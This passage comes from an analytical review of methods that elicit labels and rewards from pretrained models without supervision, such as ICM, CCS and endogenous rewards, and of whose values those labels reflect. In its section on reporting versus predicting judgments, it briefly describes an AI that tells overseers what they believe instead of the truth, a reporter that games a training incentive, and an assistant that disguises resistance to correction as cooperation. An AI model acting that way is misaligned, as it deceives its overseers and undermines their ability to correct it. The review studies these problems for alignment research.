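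Q is a reference distribution over sets of answers, and E_Q[accuracy] is the average accuracy of sets drawn from it. H(Q) is the shortest possible average description length of those sets, and KL(Q‖P) is the average number of extra bits needed because P differs from Q. (The published formula has the opposite sign before H(Q), but the identity used in the proof requires the sign given here.) Qiu and colleagues take Q to be the process that generates the correct answers, or a sharpened version of it. Only the last term depends on P, so the guarantee is strongest when P is closest to Q. They argue that a pretrained model is the best choice of P in practice because it has learned from the largest available sample.

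The theorem doesn't directly cover ICM, because it assumes N correct labels and ICM has none. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that the pretraining text can take the place of those labels, and give a heuristic argument for it. The theorem also requires δ to be so small that log₂(1/δ) far exceeds the length of the description. If the description takes 100 bits and log₂(1/δ) is 1,000, then with 2,000 correct labels the second term alone subtracts 1 from the guaranteed accuracy, which makes the guarantee worthless. With 20,000 labels it subtracts 0.32. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that the method with the best worst-case guarantee may still do worse than others in typical cases, and they haven't run the comparison.

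Values raise a more basic problem, because the theorem defines accuracy as agreement with answers drawn from the process that generates the data. For arithmetic, we can reasonably hope that this process favors correct answers. Qiu and colleagues' precise condition is that the true set of answers has a shorter description under the prior than an average set does. For a contested value, no set of answers counts as correct until someone specifies whose answers to use. If the standard is the verdicts of the people who wrote the training text, a pretrained model is the natural prior, and the reward encodes the text distribution. But the theorem does not imply that a pretrained model is close to the developer's verdicts, if those are the standard instead.

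To optimize for good values instead of truth, Qiu and colleagues recommend a different prior, such as a model already trained with RLHF on safety-focused data. The developer's intent would then enter through the human labels used in that earlier training. They also warn that a small difference between the prior and what the developer wants has only a modest effect on accuracy, but can have an arbitrarily large effect on alignment under optimization.

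They tested several priors by checking whether highly rated AI models also gave more coherent answers. As the model supplying the prior got larger, the trend was most favorable for pretrained models and least favorable for chat models trained on human preferences. But the ratings came from LMArena, where users vote for the answer they like better, so the test measures popularity at least as much as truth.

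Coherence could still improve moral judgments by exposing contradictions. A version of this idea is John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, the state people reach by adjusting their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people came to see slavery as immoral because it was inconsistent with innate human rights. Many abolitionists did argue this way, but many slaveholders resolved the same contradiction by keeping slavery and deciding that the rights belonged only to some people. A coherence objective favors whichever resolution has the shorter description under the prior. That is surely abolition for a model trained on modern text, but it might not be for one trained only on the newspapers and sermons of a slaveholding society.

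### Rewards from the probability of an answer

ICM asks a model for its verdict on an answer. One can also skip the verdict and use the probability of the answer itself as the reward. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, justify this through *inverse reinforcement learning*, which starts from a record of an expert's behavior and infers what the expert was trying to achieve. They treat the training text as the record and each token, a word or piece of a word, as an action. They then prove that ordinary next-token prediction already solves one version of the inference problem. When the text so far is s and the next token is a, their "endogenous reward" is

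r(s, a) = α·log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

π is the model's probability, s′ is the text with the new token added, and α is a scaling constant. V estimates the reward still to come, and the researchers compute it from the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. Over a complete answer the intermediate values of V cancel, which leaves

r(answer) = α·log π(answer | prompt) + V(prompt)

Two answers to the same prompt share the last term, so the more probable answer always gets the higher reward. With α = 1, an answer three times as probable as the other has a 75% chance of winning the comparison under the Bradley-Terry formula.

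Li and colleagues' first theorem bounds the mismatch between this reward and the expert's real preferences. It assumes that the expert behaves optimally for some unknown reward, apart from a built-in taste for variety. If ε is the largest difference between the log-probabilities that the expert and the model give to any token, and H is the answer's length in tokens, then the preference probabilities implied by this reward and the expert's differ by at most αHε/2. For 500-token answers and α = 1, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.004, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Li and colleagues also prove that reinforcement learning with the endogenous reward makes errors grow in proportion to the answer's length instead of its square. Extracting a new reward from the improved model and training again brings no further improvement.

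The "expert" in these theorems is whoever produced the training data. If a company fine-tunes a model on answers by its own writers, the expert is that group of writers. For a pretrained model, the expert is everyone whose writing is in the training text, treated as a single author who writes things more often the more they value them. That assumption is hard to believe of real writers, who produce a lot of boilerplate, politeness and spam without valuing it in proportion to its frequency. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this reward might reinforce a model's own biases, including a bias toward outputs that are familiar but false or harmful.

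The experimental results are good, but they don't test a raw pretrained model's values. The model used, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had already been through post-training, so its probabilities contained whatever values its developer had taught it. On RM-Bench, a benchmark of paired answers, its endogenous reward picked the correct answer 70.2% of the time. The best of four reward models trained on preference data scored 70.1%, and the best method that asked the same Qwen model for a verdict scored 64.6%. The endogenous reward scored 91.2% on safety but was close to chance on code and on the pairs that the benchmark classes as hard.

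In another test, Li and colleagues used the reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. In their example, the original model fails to solve the problem, drifts into nonsense and starts writing Python code, while the trained model gives a short, clear solution. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model staying on topic.

A third experiment gives clearer evidence of whose values such a reward encodes. Li and colleagues took a dataset of preferences from four fields, along with the prompt its creators had written for each field, and tested every prompt on comparisons from all four. With the prompt for academic work, the reward agreed with the preferred answer on 77% of academic comparisons. With the prompt for entertainment, it agreed on only 30% of the same comparisons, so it usually favored the other answer. The model's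 parameters were the same in both cases. We would expect the labels to depend this strongly on the description of the judge if the model were predicting a human verdict.

Verdicts are a special case of the endogenous reward. If the prompt contains a question and an answer and then asks "Is the answer correct?", the reward for "Yes" is, up to a constant, the logarithm of its probability. The labels that Wen and colleagues elicited from the words "True" and "False" have the same form. The relevant expert is then someone who would write that verdict after reading the answer, rather than someone who would write the answer. A flattering comment on a poem might be common in the training text but still get a poor verdict from the kind of writer who reviews comments.

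Verdicts also have a practical advantage. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of reward model trained on the same preferences. An *implicit* reward model scores an answer by how much more probable the trained model makes it than a reference model does. An *explicit* one adds a small layer that computes a score from the language model's internal representation of the answer. In one experiment, the researchers trained both kinds to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over those that disagreed. Both were perfect on the original wordings. On paraphrased answers, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit ones chose correctly only about 2% of the time.

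An accuracy of 2% is far below chance, so the implicit models had learned to prefer paraphrased disagreement. Razin and colleagues attribute this to how training changes probabilities. Different ways of agreeing compete for probability at the same point in a sentence, so making one more probable can make the others less so. Answers with similar meanings have similar internal representations, so a score computed from those representations carries over to new wordings. In a simplified setting with one-token answers and fixed representations, the researchers prove that an implicit reward model never exceeds 50% accuracy on answers it hasn't seen, however long it trains.

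The difference was smaller on ordinary data. After training on a collection of chat preferences, explicit models scored 75% on new examples and implicit models scored 65%. When the answers were paraphrased or translated, explicit models scored 67% and implicit models scored 60%. Implicit models did better when the subject changed to mathematics and code, scoring 72% while explicit models scored 62%.

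Li and colleagues' reward isn't trained on preferences, so this account of what goes wrong in training doesn't directly apply to it. But it also depends on an answer's exact words, so sensible remarks score lower when phrased unusually. Longer answers tend to score lower too, because every extra token lowers the total probability. Neither tendency reflects anyone's idea of helpfulness. Razin and colleagues found that models trained to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a response is good behave like explicit reward models, which is encouraging for methods that elicit verdicts.

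### Reporting a judgment or predicting one

The judges in the mixture differ in what they know as well as in what they value. A contractor may want working code and still approve a faulty program because it passes the obvious tests. A model could label that program according to what it can tell about the code or according to what the contractor would say. The direct translator and the human simulator in Christiano and colleagues' vault example differ in the same way when the camera shows a diamond that is no longer there.

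Training data may never distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. Both give the same answer whenever people judge correctly, so measuring error on those examples cannot tell them apart. Their answers would differ where people are wrong without realizing it, but nobody can supply the correct labels for those examples. Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* argues that training therefore gives the AI no reason to prefer telling the truth over telling questioners what the questioners believe.

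Researchers have tried to break the tie with extra training incentives, such as rewarding a reporter whose answers vary with the details of the AI system's internal state, since an imitation of a human would ignore most of those details. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a human simulator could still earn this reward. The simulator could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible after watching the footage. Its answers would then vary with the state without reporting anything about it. If imitating a human is much simpler than translating the system's knowledge, it stays simpler with the random numbers added.

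Eliciting labels without supervision removes the human errors that a reporter could learn to copy, but a consistency objective doesn't supply the missing examples. Someone deceived by the camera believes that the diamond is in its place, the vault is closed and no thief came, and these beliefs are consistent with one another. In the mixture, the human simulator is a judge with a high prior, because people with limited information wrote most of the training text. Very little of that text can come from a judge who knows everything the model knows. The objective could still select such a judge if its answers are more predictable, as may happen in mathematics, where correct answers follow from the problem and mistakes vary. This is less likely on questions where people all make the same mistake.

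With values, it isn't obvious what a direct translator would translate. The diamond is either in the vault or not, but many philosophers doubt that there is a comparable fact about whether the law should permit assisted dying. The distinction between a direct translator and a simulator doesn't always need such a fact, because once someone has specified a standard, there is usually a fact about what it implies. If the standard is that a program should work, a faulty program fails it, whatever the contractor thinks. If a developer wants assistants to accept correction, an answer that disguises resistance as cooperation fails that standard even if it would fool the developer. In both cases, a reporter that applies the standard to everything the model knows would give a different label from a simulator that predicts the verdict of someone who knows less.

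A report of what a judge's values imply and a prediction of what the judge would say converge as the judge learns more. Suppose a well-informed person with time to reflect still supports assisted dying. The report and the prediction then give the same label, and the only question left is why this person should be the judge, which can't be settled by consistency or more knowledge.

There is also a reason to expect pretraining to help less with values than with facts. A model that predicts many kinds of writers benefits from an accurate picture of the world, because the world influences what all of them write, including those who are mistaken about it. That gives the truth a special position among the beliefs the model represents, which no set of values obviously shares. To predict both sides of a debate on assisted dying, the model needs to represent what each side cares about, but not which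 side is right. A moral realist, who believes there are moral facts, could reply that such facts also influence what people write by gradually changing their minds, as may have happened with slavery. Even then, a model could predict the text just as well by learning what people in each period believed.

A label that follows the developer's intent on a hard case therefore has to come from a judge who holds the developer's standard and knows what the model knows. The training text may contain no such judge, and the model would then have to construct one by combining some writers' values with other writers' knowledge.

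## Benchmark experiments: how closely elicited labels agree with human judgments

When a benchmark already has labels, called golden labels, researchers can hide them, have the model label the examples itself, and measure how well the two sets match. Wen and colleagues tested ICM this way and found its labels about as useful for training as golden ones on most tasks. What we can infer from this about the values in ICM's labels depends on where the golden labels came from, because some record facts and others record people's preferences.

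### Results on standard tasks

Wen and colleagues used three main tasks. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and the model marks candidate answers as correct or incorrect. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and the model marks solutions written by language models. Alpaca contains pairs of assistant answers to users' requests, and the model picks the more helpful and harmless one. In a fourth task, the model guesses which of two blog posts a man wrote.

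For each main task, ICM labeled between 2,000 and 2,600 examples. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained model on these labels and tested it on examples it hadn't seen. They repeated this with reference labels and with labels from GPT-4o, a finished OpenAI assistant. The pretrained model was Llama 3.1 8B for mathematics and Llama 3.1 70B for the other tasks.

| Task | Source of the golden labels | Accuracy with ICM labels | With reference labels | With GPT-4o labels |
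|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | The benchmark's answer key | 90.9% | 92.0% (golden) | 81.9% |
| GSM8K | Known solutions, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet checking the steps | 77.0% | 78.1% (golden) | 75.1% |
| Alpaca | Majority vote of four people | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person per pair) | 65.2% |
| Author's gender | What the bloggers reported | 79.7% | 80.5% (golden) | 77.0% |

The researchers write that they first thought these results were too good to be true. They reran the experiments on a copy of the data with the labels deleted, and one researcher independently replicated the findings on a pretrained Claude model.

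The Alpaca result attracted the most interest because ICM did better than human labels there. The lead is small, about 23 of the 933 test comparisons, and sampling error on a single accuracy figure from a test of that size is about 1.5 points. The human labels were also at a disadvantage, since each came from one person and the test used a majority vote.

To test whether any mostly correct labels would produce these results, Wen and colleagues took correct labels and flipped some at random until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models that saw ICM's labels as examples did substantially better than models that saw the randomly altered ones. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, found the same when they used ICM to predict how people in 13 countries answer survey questions. ICM's labels beat equally accurate but less coherent ones by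 five to eight points, depending on which of the study's figures one uses.

ICM's errors must therefore follow a pattern. Wen and colleagues suspect that the labels fit the model's own understanding of the task, even where it differs from the golden labels. This helps on a benchmark, where a slightly different concept of correctness still gives mostly correct answers. It is less reassuring in a reward, because random errors tend to cancel out when a reward model trains on thousands of labels, but the model learns consistent errors.

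The experiments also support the theoretical point that consistency alone does little to determine the labels. CCS, which relies on consistency, reached only 53% on Alpaca. But without the rule against contradictions, ICM almost always gave every Alpaca comparison the same label. On TruthfulQA, removing the rule rarely had this effect and did only moderate harm.

### An author's gender and poems about the sun

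Guessing an author's gender is a useful test because people are bad at it. Wen and colleagues hired five native English speakers with experience in reading and writing, who chose correctly on 60% of 100 test pairs. On the 48 pairs meant to serve as examples for the model, they scored 53.8%. A model trained on ICM's labels scored about 80% and did as well as one trained on the correct answers.

If the model had been predicting what these annotators would say, it would have been right only about 60% of the time. Two sets of labels with accuracies of 80% and 60% must differ on at least a fifth of all pairs. So this result counts against the view that the labels encode a predicted human verdict, at least when the judge is an ordinary reader and the question is factual. It doesn't distinguish between the other two candidates, because the developer wanted the true answer and the training text contains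 enough writing by men and women to reveal how their subjects and styles differ on average.

The result is also hard to extend to values. Researchers can check gender labels against what bloggers report about themselves, but they have no similar standard, independent of anyone's guess, for whether a candid answer to a poet is better than a kind one.

The sun poems test the opposite situation, in which the developer knows the right answer and the model has no way to find out. Wen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, kept the pairs in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and declared that poem better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance.

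This failure confirms that the labels can follow the developer's intent only where the ordinary meaning of the words expresses it. The result is consistent with the labels reflecting either the text distribution or the predicted human verdict, since neither critics nor typical readers rank poems by whether they mention the sun.

A more realistic developer would use "harmless" almost as everyone else does, but with one added requirement, such as that an assistant must accept correction. A benchmark with few comparisons about correction would barely show the difference between the developer's meaning and the usual one. The difference is visible in the sun poems because the private meaning decides every comparison.

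### How much the wording contributes

Shrivastava and colleagues asked how much of ICM's success simpler methods could reproduce. They calculated how much of the performance gap between a model given no examples and one given many correctly labeled examples each method closed. Examples with random labels closed between 53% and 93% of the gap, depending on the task. Bootstrapping with a consistency check closed between 83% and 100%.

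Correct labels mattered more on GSM8K than on Alpaca. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at about 61% with random labels and reached 68% with correct ones. On Alpaca, random labels lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, and a single randomly labeled example was nearly enough, so the phrase "more helpful and harmless" must have invoked a concept the model already had.

This weakens one argument that Wen and colleagues made about their results. They couldn't check whether Llama's training text included the benchmarks, so they took some reassurance from the model's near-chance score when it saw no examples. But if one meaningless example is enough to raise the score on Alpaca, the low score mostly reflected confusion about the format and is weak evidence about what the model had read.

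The concept a model already has suits a developer who means helpfulness in the ordinary sense, but the experiment doesn't show whose idea of helpfulness the model applied in response to the phrase.

Additional training data improves accuracy more with golden labels than with elicited ones. Wen and colleagues used about 2,000 examples per task. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased this to about 30,000 on GSM8K and Alpaca, accuracy with golden labels rose by around ten points. Models trained on their own labels gained less, and in most cases nothing. Some fell to between 50% and 55% accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM itself at this size.

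Shrivastava and colleagues think that large training runs teach a model something new instead of only eliciting existing knowledge. On GSM8K, training may add mathematical knowledge. On Alpaca, the right answer is whatever the annotators preferred, so training can only add something that helps predict their preferences, whether a better grasp of helpfulness or more knowledge of their tastes. The elicited labels therefore can't have captured everything that would help predict these annotators' judgments.

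Wen and colleagues describe the consistency rule for TruthfulQA as a ban on calling two different answers true. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule in practice grouped answers by their golden labels, so all the wrong answers to a question had to receive the same label. For the question of which is the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government, the wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. A model that can identify London as a capital can then label the whole group correctly, even if it can't reliably label some of the others on their own. The rule therefore gives the model part of the answer key, so 90.9% is an unreliable measure of what it could do unaided.

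ICM was also difficult to reproduce. Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code with settings that the original researchers confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the program had finished 256 examples. On author's gender, it peaked at about 65% and drifted down to 60%. Other researchers told them of similar trouble. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the decline, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

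Pretrained models can label these tasks well without ICM, since bootstrapping was nearly as accurate. On author's gender, Llama scored about 75% with no examples. But Shrivastava and colleagues describe their conditions as idealized. True and false answers were about equally common, every example had an objective label, and no other feature was more salient than the right answer. They expected the methods to do worse on data without these advantages, and later experiments with planted features confirmed this.

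### Moral judgments

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei tested ICM on moral questions using four pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their first benchmark, Norm Bank, contains claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". On a sample of 2,024 claims, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with every model. Without examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored little better than chance and Llama 3.1 70B scored about 75%.

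Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, assembled Norm Bank to train a model called Delphi. Delphi predicted 92.8% of Norm Bank's judgments correctly, compared with 60.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3. They took GPT-3's score as a sign that AI systems need explicit moral teaching. The ICM study used different models and question formats, so the two studies' scores aren't directly comparable, but its result suggests that a model can have a good deal of moral knowledge and still score low with a simple prompt.

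The second benchmark, ETHICS, has separate tests for different moral theories. ICM helped most with everyday morality, where accuracy rose from 65% to 86% with Llama 3.1 8B and from 67% to 96% with Mistral 7B. On the tests of duty and justice, Llama 3.1 8B improved from about 58% to 80%. Accuracy improved least on the utilitarian test, from 52% to 60% with the same model.

The researchers attribute the weak utilitarian result to the difficulty of weighing consequences for several people. The prompt's wording may also contribute. In their sample item, someone plays hide-and-seek with a younger brother, who either giggles and smiles or gets tired enough to nap without whining. The model is first asked which statement is "more useful" and then has to judge which is "more pleasant". The giggling is more pleasant, but someone looking after the child might find the nap more useful.

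The golden labels came from a fairly narrow group of people. The ETHICS researchers recruited English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain through Amazon's crowdwork platform, and took longer cases from a Reddit forum where users vote on who behaved badly in a dispute. Norm Bank includes the everyday-morality part of ETHICS. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the Delphi study, points out that all of Norm Bank's original sources drew at least partly on Reddit, and that, where the sources give demographic details, the annotators were overwhelmingly white and based in the United States. Jiang and colleagues accept that the judgments mainly reflect 21st-century American expectations, and present them as a record of what people think, without endorsing them.

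These origins make the candidate answers especially hard to tell apart. The text that language models train on probably includes many Reddit discussions, along with the comments that deliver the verdicts. If so, the text distribution and a typical annotator's judgment come from similar people discussing similar cases, and a model could score well by following either one.

### Rights, and the word "should"

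The third benchmark in the moral study combines 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, which gives 8,094 claims such as "women have the right to equal pay". It doesn't rely on annotators' verdicts. Pretrained models got 11.97% of the claims wrong and chat models 9.85%. ICM mislabeled 4.1%, or about 330. The researchers interpret the lower error rate as a decrease in social bias.

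Jiang and colleagues, who designed the test, explicitly assumed that everyone should have every right, so they counted any denial as bias. But most of the claims are about what rights people *have*, not what rights they should have. One of them, with the blanks filled in, is that people from North Korea have the right to leave any country, including their own. This is defensible as a statement about international law but false as a description of life in North Korea. Other items are claims that a group's members "are arbitrarily arrested, detained, or exiled", and the model must deny this for every group, including refugees, to be marked correct.

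A model that reports the facts will therefore make some "errors", and fewer errors could mean less accuracy about the world as well as less bias. Delphi's errors partly fit this reading. It denied rights most often to poor and homeless people and to people from North Korea and the Middle East, who are often denied them in reality. But facts can't be the whole explanation, because it denied no rights on the basis of gender or sexual orientation, although women and gay people also lack many of these rights in parts of the world.

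Changing "have" to "should have" made errors much rarer in the moral study and also cut Delphi's error rate from 1.3% to 0.2%. If the models took the new wording as a moral question and answered it as one, the developer's intent does reach the labels through the choice of wording.

The new wording also changed the answer key. In the original version, 7 of the 38 statements describe abuses, such as slavery and torture, so the correct answer is "False". In the revised version, these statements are reworded to say that people should *not* suffer the abuses, so "True" is correct for all 38. A model that agreed with everything would get 18% of the original statements wrong and none of the revised ones, so some of the improvement may come from a tendency to agree. A fairer comparison would keep some false moral claims, such as that a group should be held in slavery.

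ICM's advantage on the original claims is similarly ambiguous. The wording alone determines the correct label, since claims with "have the right to" are always true and claims with "are tortured" are always false, whichever group they name. Mutual predictability rewards labels that follow such a pattern. A labeler that ignored the groups would get a perfect score, and although this could reasonably be described as treating people equally, it requires no view about equality.

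### What agreement with people can establish

Alpaca is closest to the data that trains real assistants, and its golden labels are human preferences. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) collected them for *AlpacaFarm*, a set of tools for studying how models learn from feedback. The researchers judged 25 comparisons themselves, gave the same comparisons to 34 crowdworkers, and kept the 16 who agreed with them more than 70% of the time. They later dropped one worker whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time. The labels therefore reflect the researchers' preferences as well as the workers'.

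The workers also answered a somewhat different question than the model did. Their instructions were to consider whether a response was helpful, natural and accurate, and which one they liked better, then to rely on their own judgment. The instructions don't mention harm, whereas Wen and colleagues asked the model which response was more helpful *and harmless*. This difference seldom matters on everyday requests, which is another sign that the benchmark does little to test it.

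Even these selected workers often disagreed. One worker's choice matched the majority of three others only 66% of the time, so ICM's 68.0% is about what one would expect from another competent person. Whether that is close to the best possible score depends on why the workers disagreed. If they were unanimous on 32% of comparisons and chose at random on the rest, a single worker would match the majority 66% of the time, and no labeler could do better. If instead each worker gave the typical verdict with a probability of 74% on every comparison, a single worker would still match the majority 66% of the time, but a labeler who always gave the typical verdict would score 83%.

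The ten-point gain from more golden labels suggests that the limit is well above 66%. ICM's labels would then fall some way short of a perfect forecast. But the accuracy figure can't show whether the model is predicting the workers' judgments with some errors or making its own judgments, which sometimes differ from theirs. The trained model disagreed with the majority on about 300 of the 933 test comparisons. Finding out whose values it applied there would require reading those comparisons and checking whether the model made a mistake, used a different standard of helpfulness, or caught something the workers missed.

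Dubois and colleagues tried to imitate crowdworkers' judgments by giving GPT-4 and other assistants guidelines and examples and tuning the prompts. Their best single GPT-4 prompt matched the human majority 68% of the time. ICM, which was designed to work without human labels, reached the same figure, although the tests weren't identical.

Scoring labels against a majority vote also favors any consistent labeler over a single person. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with human coders who sorted texts into categories. The models generally agreed more with the majority of three coders than with the coders individually. Voting removes some of each person's errors and quirks, which makes the majority label easier to predict. This may also explain ICM's lead over single human labels on Alpaca, in which case that lead is not evidence that the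 model judges helpfulness better than people do.

Some of the agreement may not involve values. The crowdworkers preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, and an answer with a list 69% of the time. Longer answers often contain more information, which is a good reason to prefer them, but a reward that only counted words would still come within six points of ICM's score on this benchmark.

High agreement with the golden labels makes it unlikely that the elicited labels are noise or follow some feature unrelated to the question. It can also rule out a judge whose verdicts differ from the golden labels often enough, as it did for the human readers of blog posts. But it can't identify whose verdicts the elicited labels reflect when several judges would have scored about the same.

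Mahbub and colleagues showed that one pretrained model can represent the judgments of many groups. They replaced the question of which answer was better with claims of the form "The majority of Republicans would answer this question as" followed by an answer. They had Llama 3.1 70B judge these claims and used ICM to choose the labels. The labels matched the survey majorities about 90% of the time for Republicans, 89% for Democrats, and 76% for independents, whose views are more mixed. Among countries, accuracy ranged from 72% for Pakistan to 89% for Germany. The researchers caution that the labels reflect patterns in text, which may represent some populations poorly, and not direct knowledge of what people intend.

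Here the model predicted human judgments because the claim was worded as a prediction, and the group's name determined whose judgments it predicted. The same model and the same search can predict a Republican's answer or a Democrat's equally well.

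## Experiments in which truth, opinion and the requested concept come apart

Researchers have built datasets in which the facts, people's opinions and the wording of the prompt point to different labels, to test which of these an elicitation method follows. In the earliest, a fictional character states an opinion that the researchers picked at random. In later ones, a political slant or an insult points to a different label than the property the prompt asks about.

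### Alice and the movie reviews

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind were at first optimistic about CCS but became doubtful as they tested it. Their 2023 experiments used the pretrained model Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5 (11 billion) and a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. They also tried two standard ways of finding structure in a model's internal activity. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activity varies most, and k-means sorts the examples into two clusters. They ran each method from 50 random starting points.

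In the simplest test, each prompt contained a movie review, a label calling its sentiment positive or negative, and an irrelevant last word, which was "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. With Chinchilla, the accuracy of all the unsupervised methods at classifying sentiment fell to chance. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the last word instead, as did many of the CCS probes, some perfectly.

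In the next test, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert on movie reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then quoted a review, gave an opinion of it chosen at random for Alice, and asked "What do you think?" The probes predicted Alice's opinion well and the review's sentiment badly. A single mention of her opinion was enough to produce this result in Chinchilla and the ordinary T5, while the instruction-following T5 needed several.

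This looks like the human simulator from the vault example, but the prompt makes this result likely. If everyone copies Alice, the most likely continuation of "I think it is" is her opinion, so the probes may have correctly predicted what the imagined speaker would say. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that a probe could get the same score without representing anyone's opinion, by checking whether the word after "I think it is" matches the word after "Alice thinks it is".

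Another test only implied Alice's opinion. The task was to choose the topic of a short text from two options, such as a company or an animal. In three worked examples, Alice answered correctly about an album and wrongly about two companies, with the explanation that she dislikes capitalism. With Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer on new texts about companies, while staying accurate on other topics. The probes had the same data and prompt, so whether they learned the topic or Alice's answer depended only on their random starting point.

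PCA and k-means were still accurate about companies, as were the probes on the instruction-following T5. But it isn't clear that these were the methods following the prompt, because the prompt's last line began "Alice says", which calls for Alice's answer rather than the true topic.

Farquhar and colleagues ran a test on TruthfulQA in which the prompts included nobody's opinion. They added an instruction to read each question literally, research the answer carefully and avoid common myths, sometimes addressed to a "Professor Smith" and sometimes to nobody. Both versions made the probes on Chinchilla more accurate, though the results for the T5 models were less regular. The researchers called such details of a prompt irrelevant, since they don't change which answers are true. But the instruction describes somebody who wouldn't share the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests, so it changes who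 seems to be answering.

### Objections to the Alice experiments

Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, followed up a technical objection from the forum discussion of these results. In the banana test, both versions of a question end in the same word, so a probe that detected only "Banana" would give them the same score, but CCS requires opposite scores. Rohin Shah, one of the researchers, replied that the probes had learned to detect whether the text contains "Banana" or "negative" but not both.

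Marks's experiments confirmed the idea that language models represent such arbitrary combinations in a form that a simple probe can read, although Marks had run them to refute it. In Llama 2 13B, a probe could tell almost perfectly whether a statement about a city contained exactly one of the words "Alice" and "not", information of no obvious use to the model. After Marks shuffled the model's parameters, the probe did no better than one that ignored the combination. If this holds in general, a method could pick up features that nobody would think to list, so a developer couldn't validate labels by ruling out rival explanations one at a time.

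Another reader argued that a pretrained model only simulates human writers, so it has no knowledge of its own and a probe could find at most an average of what people believe. A third reader offered a counterexample that is convincing, but only for facts. In it, some children go to the kitchen for cookies, not knowing that their father has eaten all the cookies. The children all expect to find some, but a model can predict the next sentence only if it represents that there are none.

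The researchers agreed that not testing models trained to act as agents was a significant limitation, though they expected such models to simulate other people's beliefs too. They had also written statements about which people with a particular political stance tend to be mistaken, hoping to show that CCS would find those people's beliefs, but the resulting probes were all inaccurate and inconsistent. So the 2023 experiments show that a probe can track an opinion in the prompt, but not that it will track a group's opinion learned from the pretraining text, which the text distribution account would need.

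### A professor, political statements and news comments

Canavan and colleagues ran these tests on more realistic data in 2026. Besides probes, they tested methods that take labels from the model's answers. One of these methods was bootstrapping, the substitute for ICM that Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had tested in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* and that needs less compute. The experiments below used the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B.

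The mathematics data paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each grade-school problem, and the task was to pick the correct one. One variant added a line to the prompt such as "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is 12", where the number matched a randomly chosen one of the two solutions. Other variants added punctuation to one solution or rewrote it in the past or future tense.

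In the other datasets, the conflicts occurred naturally. LIAR contains political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labeled for accuracy and political side, and the two labels are uncorrelated. Civil Comments contains readers' comments from news sites, labeled for several kinds of incivility.

| Requested label | Competing feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | A professor's answer | Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy |
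| Correct solution | Extra punctuation | Most stayed within 5 points |
| Correct solution | Changed tense | Most stayed within 2 points |
| Factual correctness of a political statement | Political side | Labels matched political side better, except with PCA ensembles |
| Sexual explicitness of a comment | Toxicity | Labels matched toxicity about as well or better, except with bootstrapping |

A loss of ten points understates the professor's influence, because the professor is right half the time. If a method that is 85% accurate on the original problems adopted the professor's answer on a third of them, its accuracy would fall only to 73%.

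Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor matters more than the punctuation because agreement with a person is more salient to the model. But the professor's answer is also usually better evidence. In ordinary text, professors almost always answer grade-school problems correctly, whereas exclamation marks don't indicate which answer is right. A model that gives weight to the professor may therefore be making a reasonable inference that fails in this dataset. Likewise, if a prompt used to elicit a reward mentions that an expert or the user favors one answer, the labels may shift towards it, whether or not the developer wants that.

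The political statements give better evidence that salience determines which concept a method finds. When the requested concept was whether a statement was left-wing, every method produced labels that matched political side better than accuracy, as it should have. When the requested concept was whether the statement was factually correct, nearly all of them still did. Both requests would have worked if the prompt's wording determined the concept, and generally bad methods would have failed at both.

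An alternative explanation is that a small model doesn't know whether many of the statements are true and can detect only their political side. That is less plausible for the news comments, because sexually explicit language is usually easy to recognize, yet most methods asked about explicitness still followed toxicity at least as closely as explicitness.

This result is the closest to the concerns about rewards because toxicity is also a value judgment. The question was fairly descriptive, but a general sense that the comment was objectionable interfered with the labels. By analogy, a developer who asks which of two answers is more harmless might get labels that favor the more courteous one, even if it recommends a dangerous dose of a drug and the curt one doesn't. Nobody has tested that case. Bootstrapping, the method closest to ICM, resisted the influence of toxicity but not of political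 side, so a method that resists one salient feature may not resist another.

The comparison favored the unsupervised probes in one respect, because it relied on information that a developer without correct labels would not have. Canavan and colleagues used the correct labels to decide which end of each probe's signal meant "true", and they read the model's activity at the layer where CCS had worked best on the unmodified mathematics problems.

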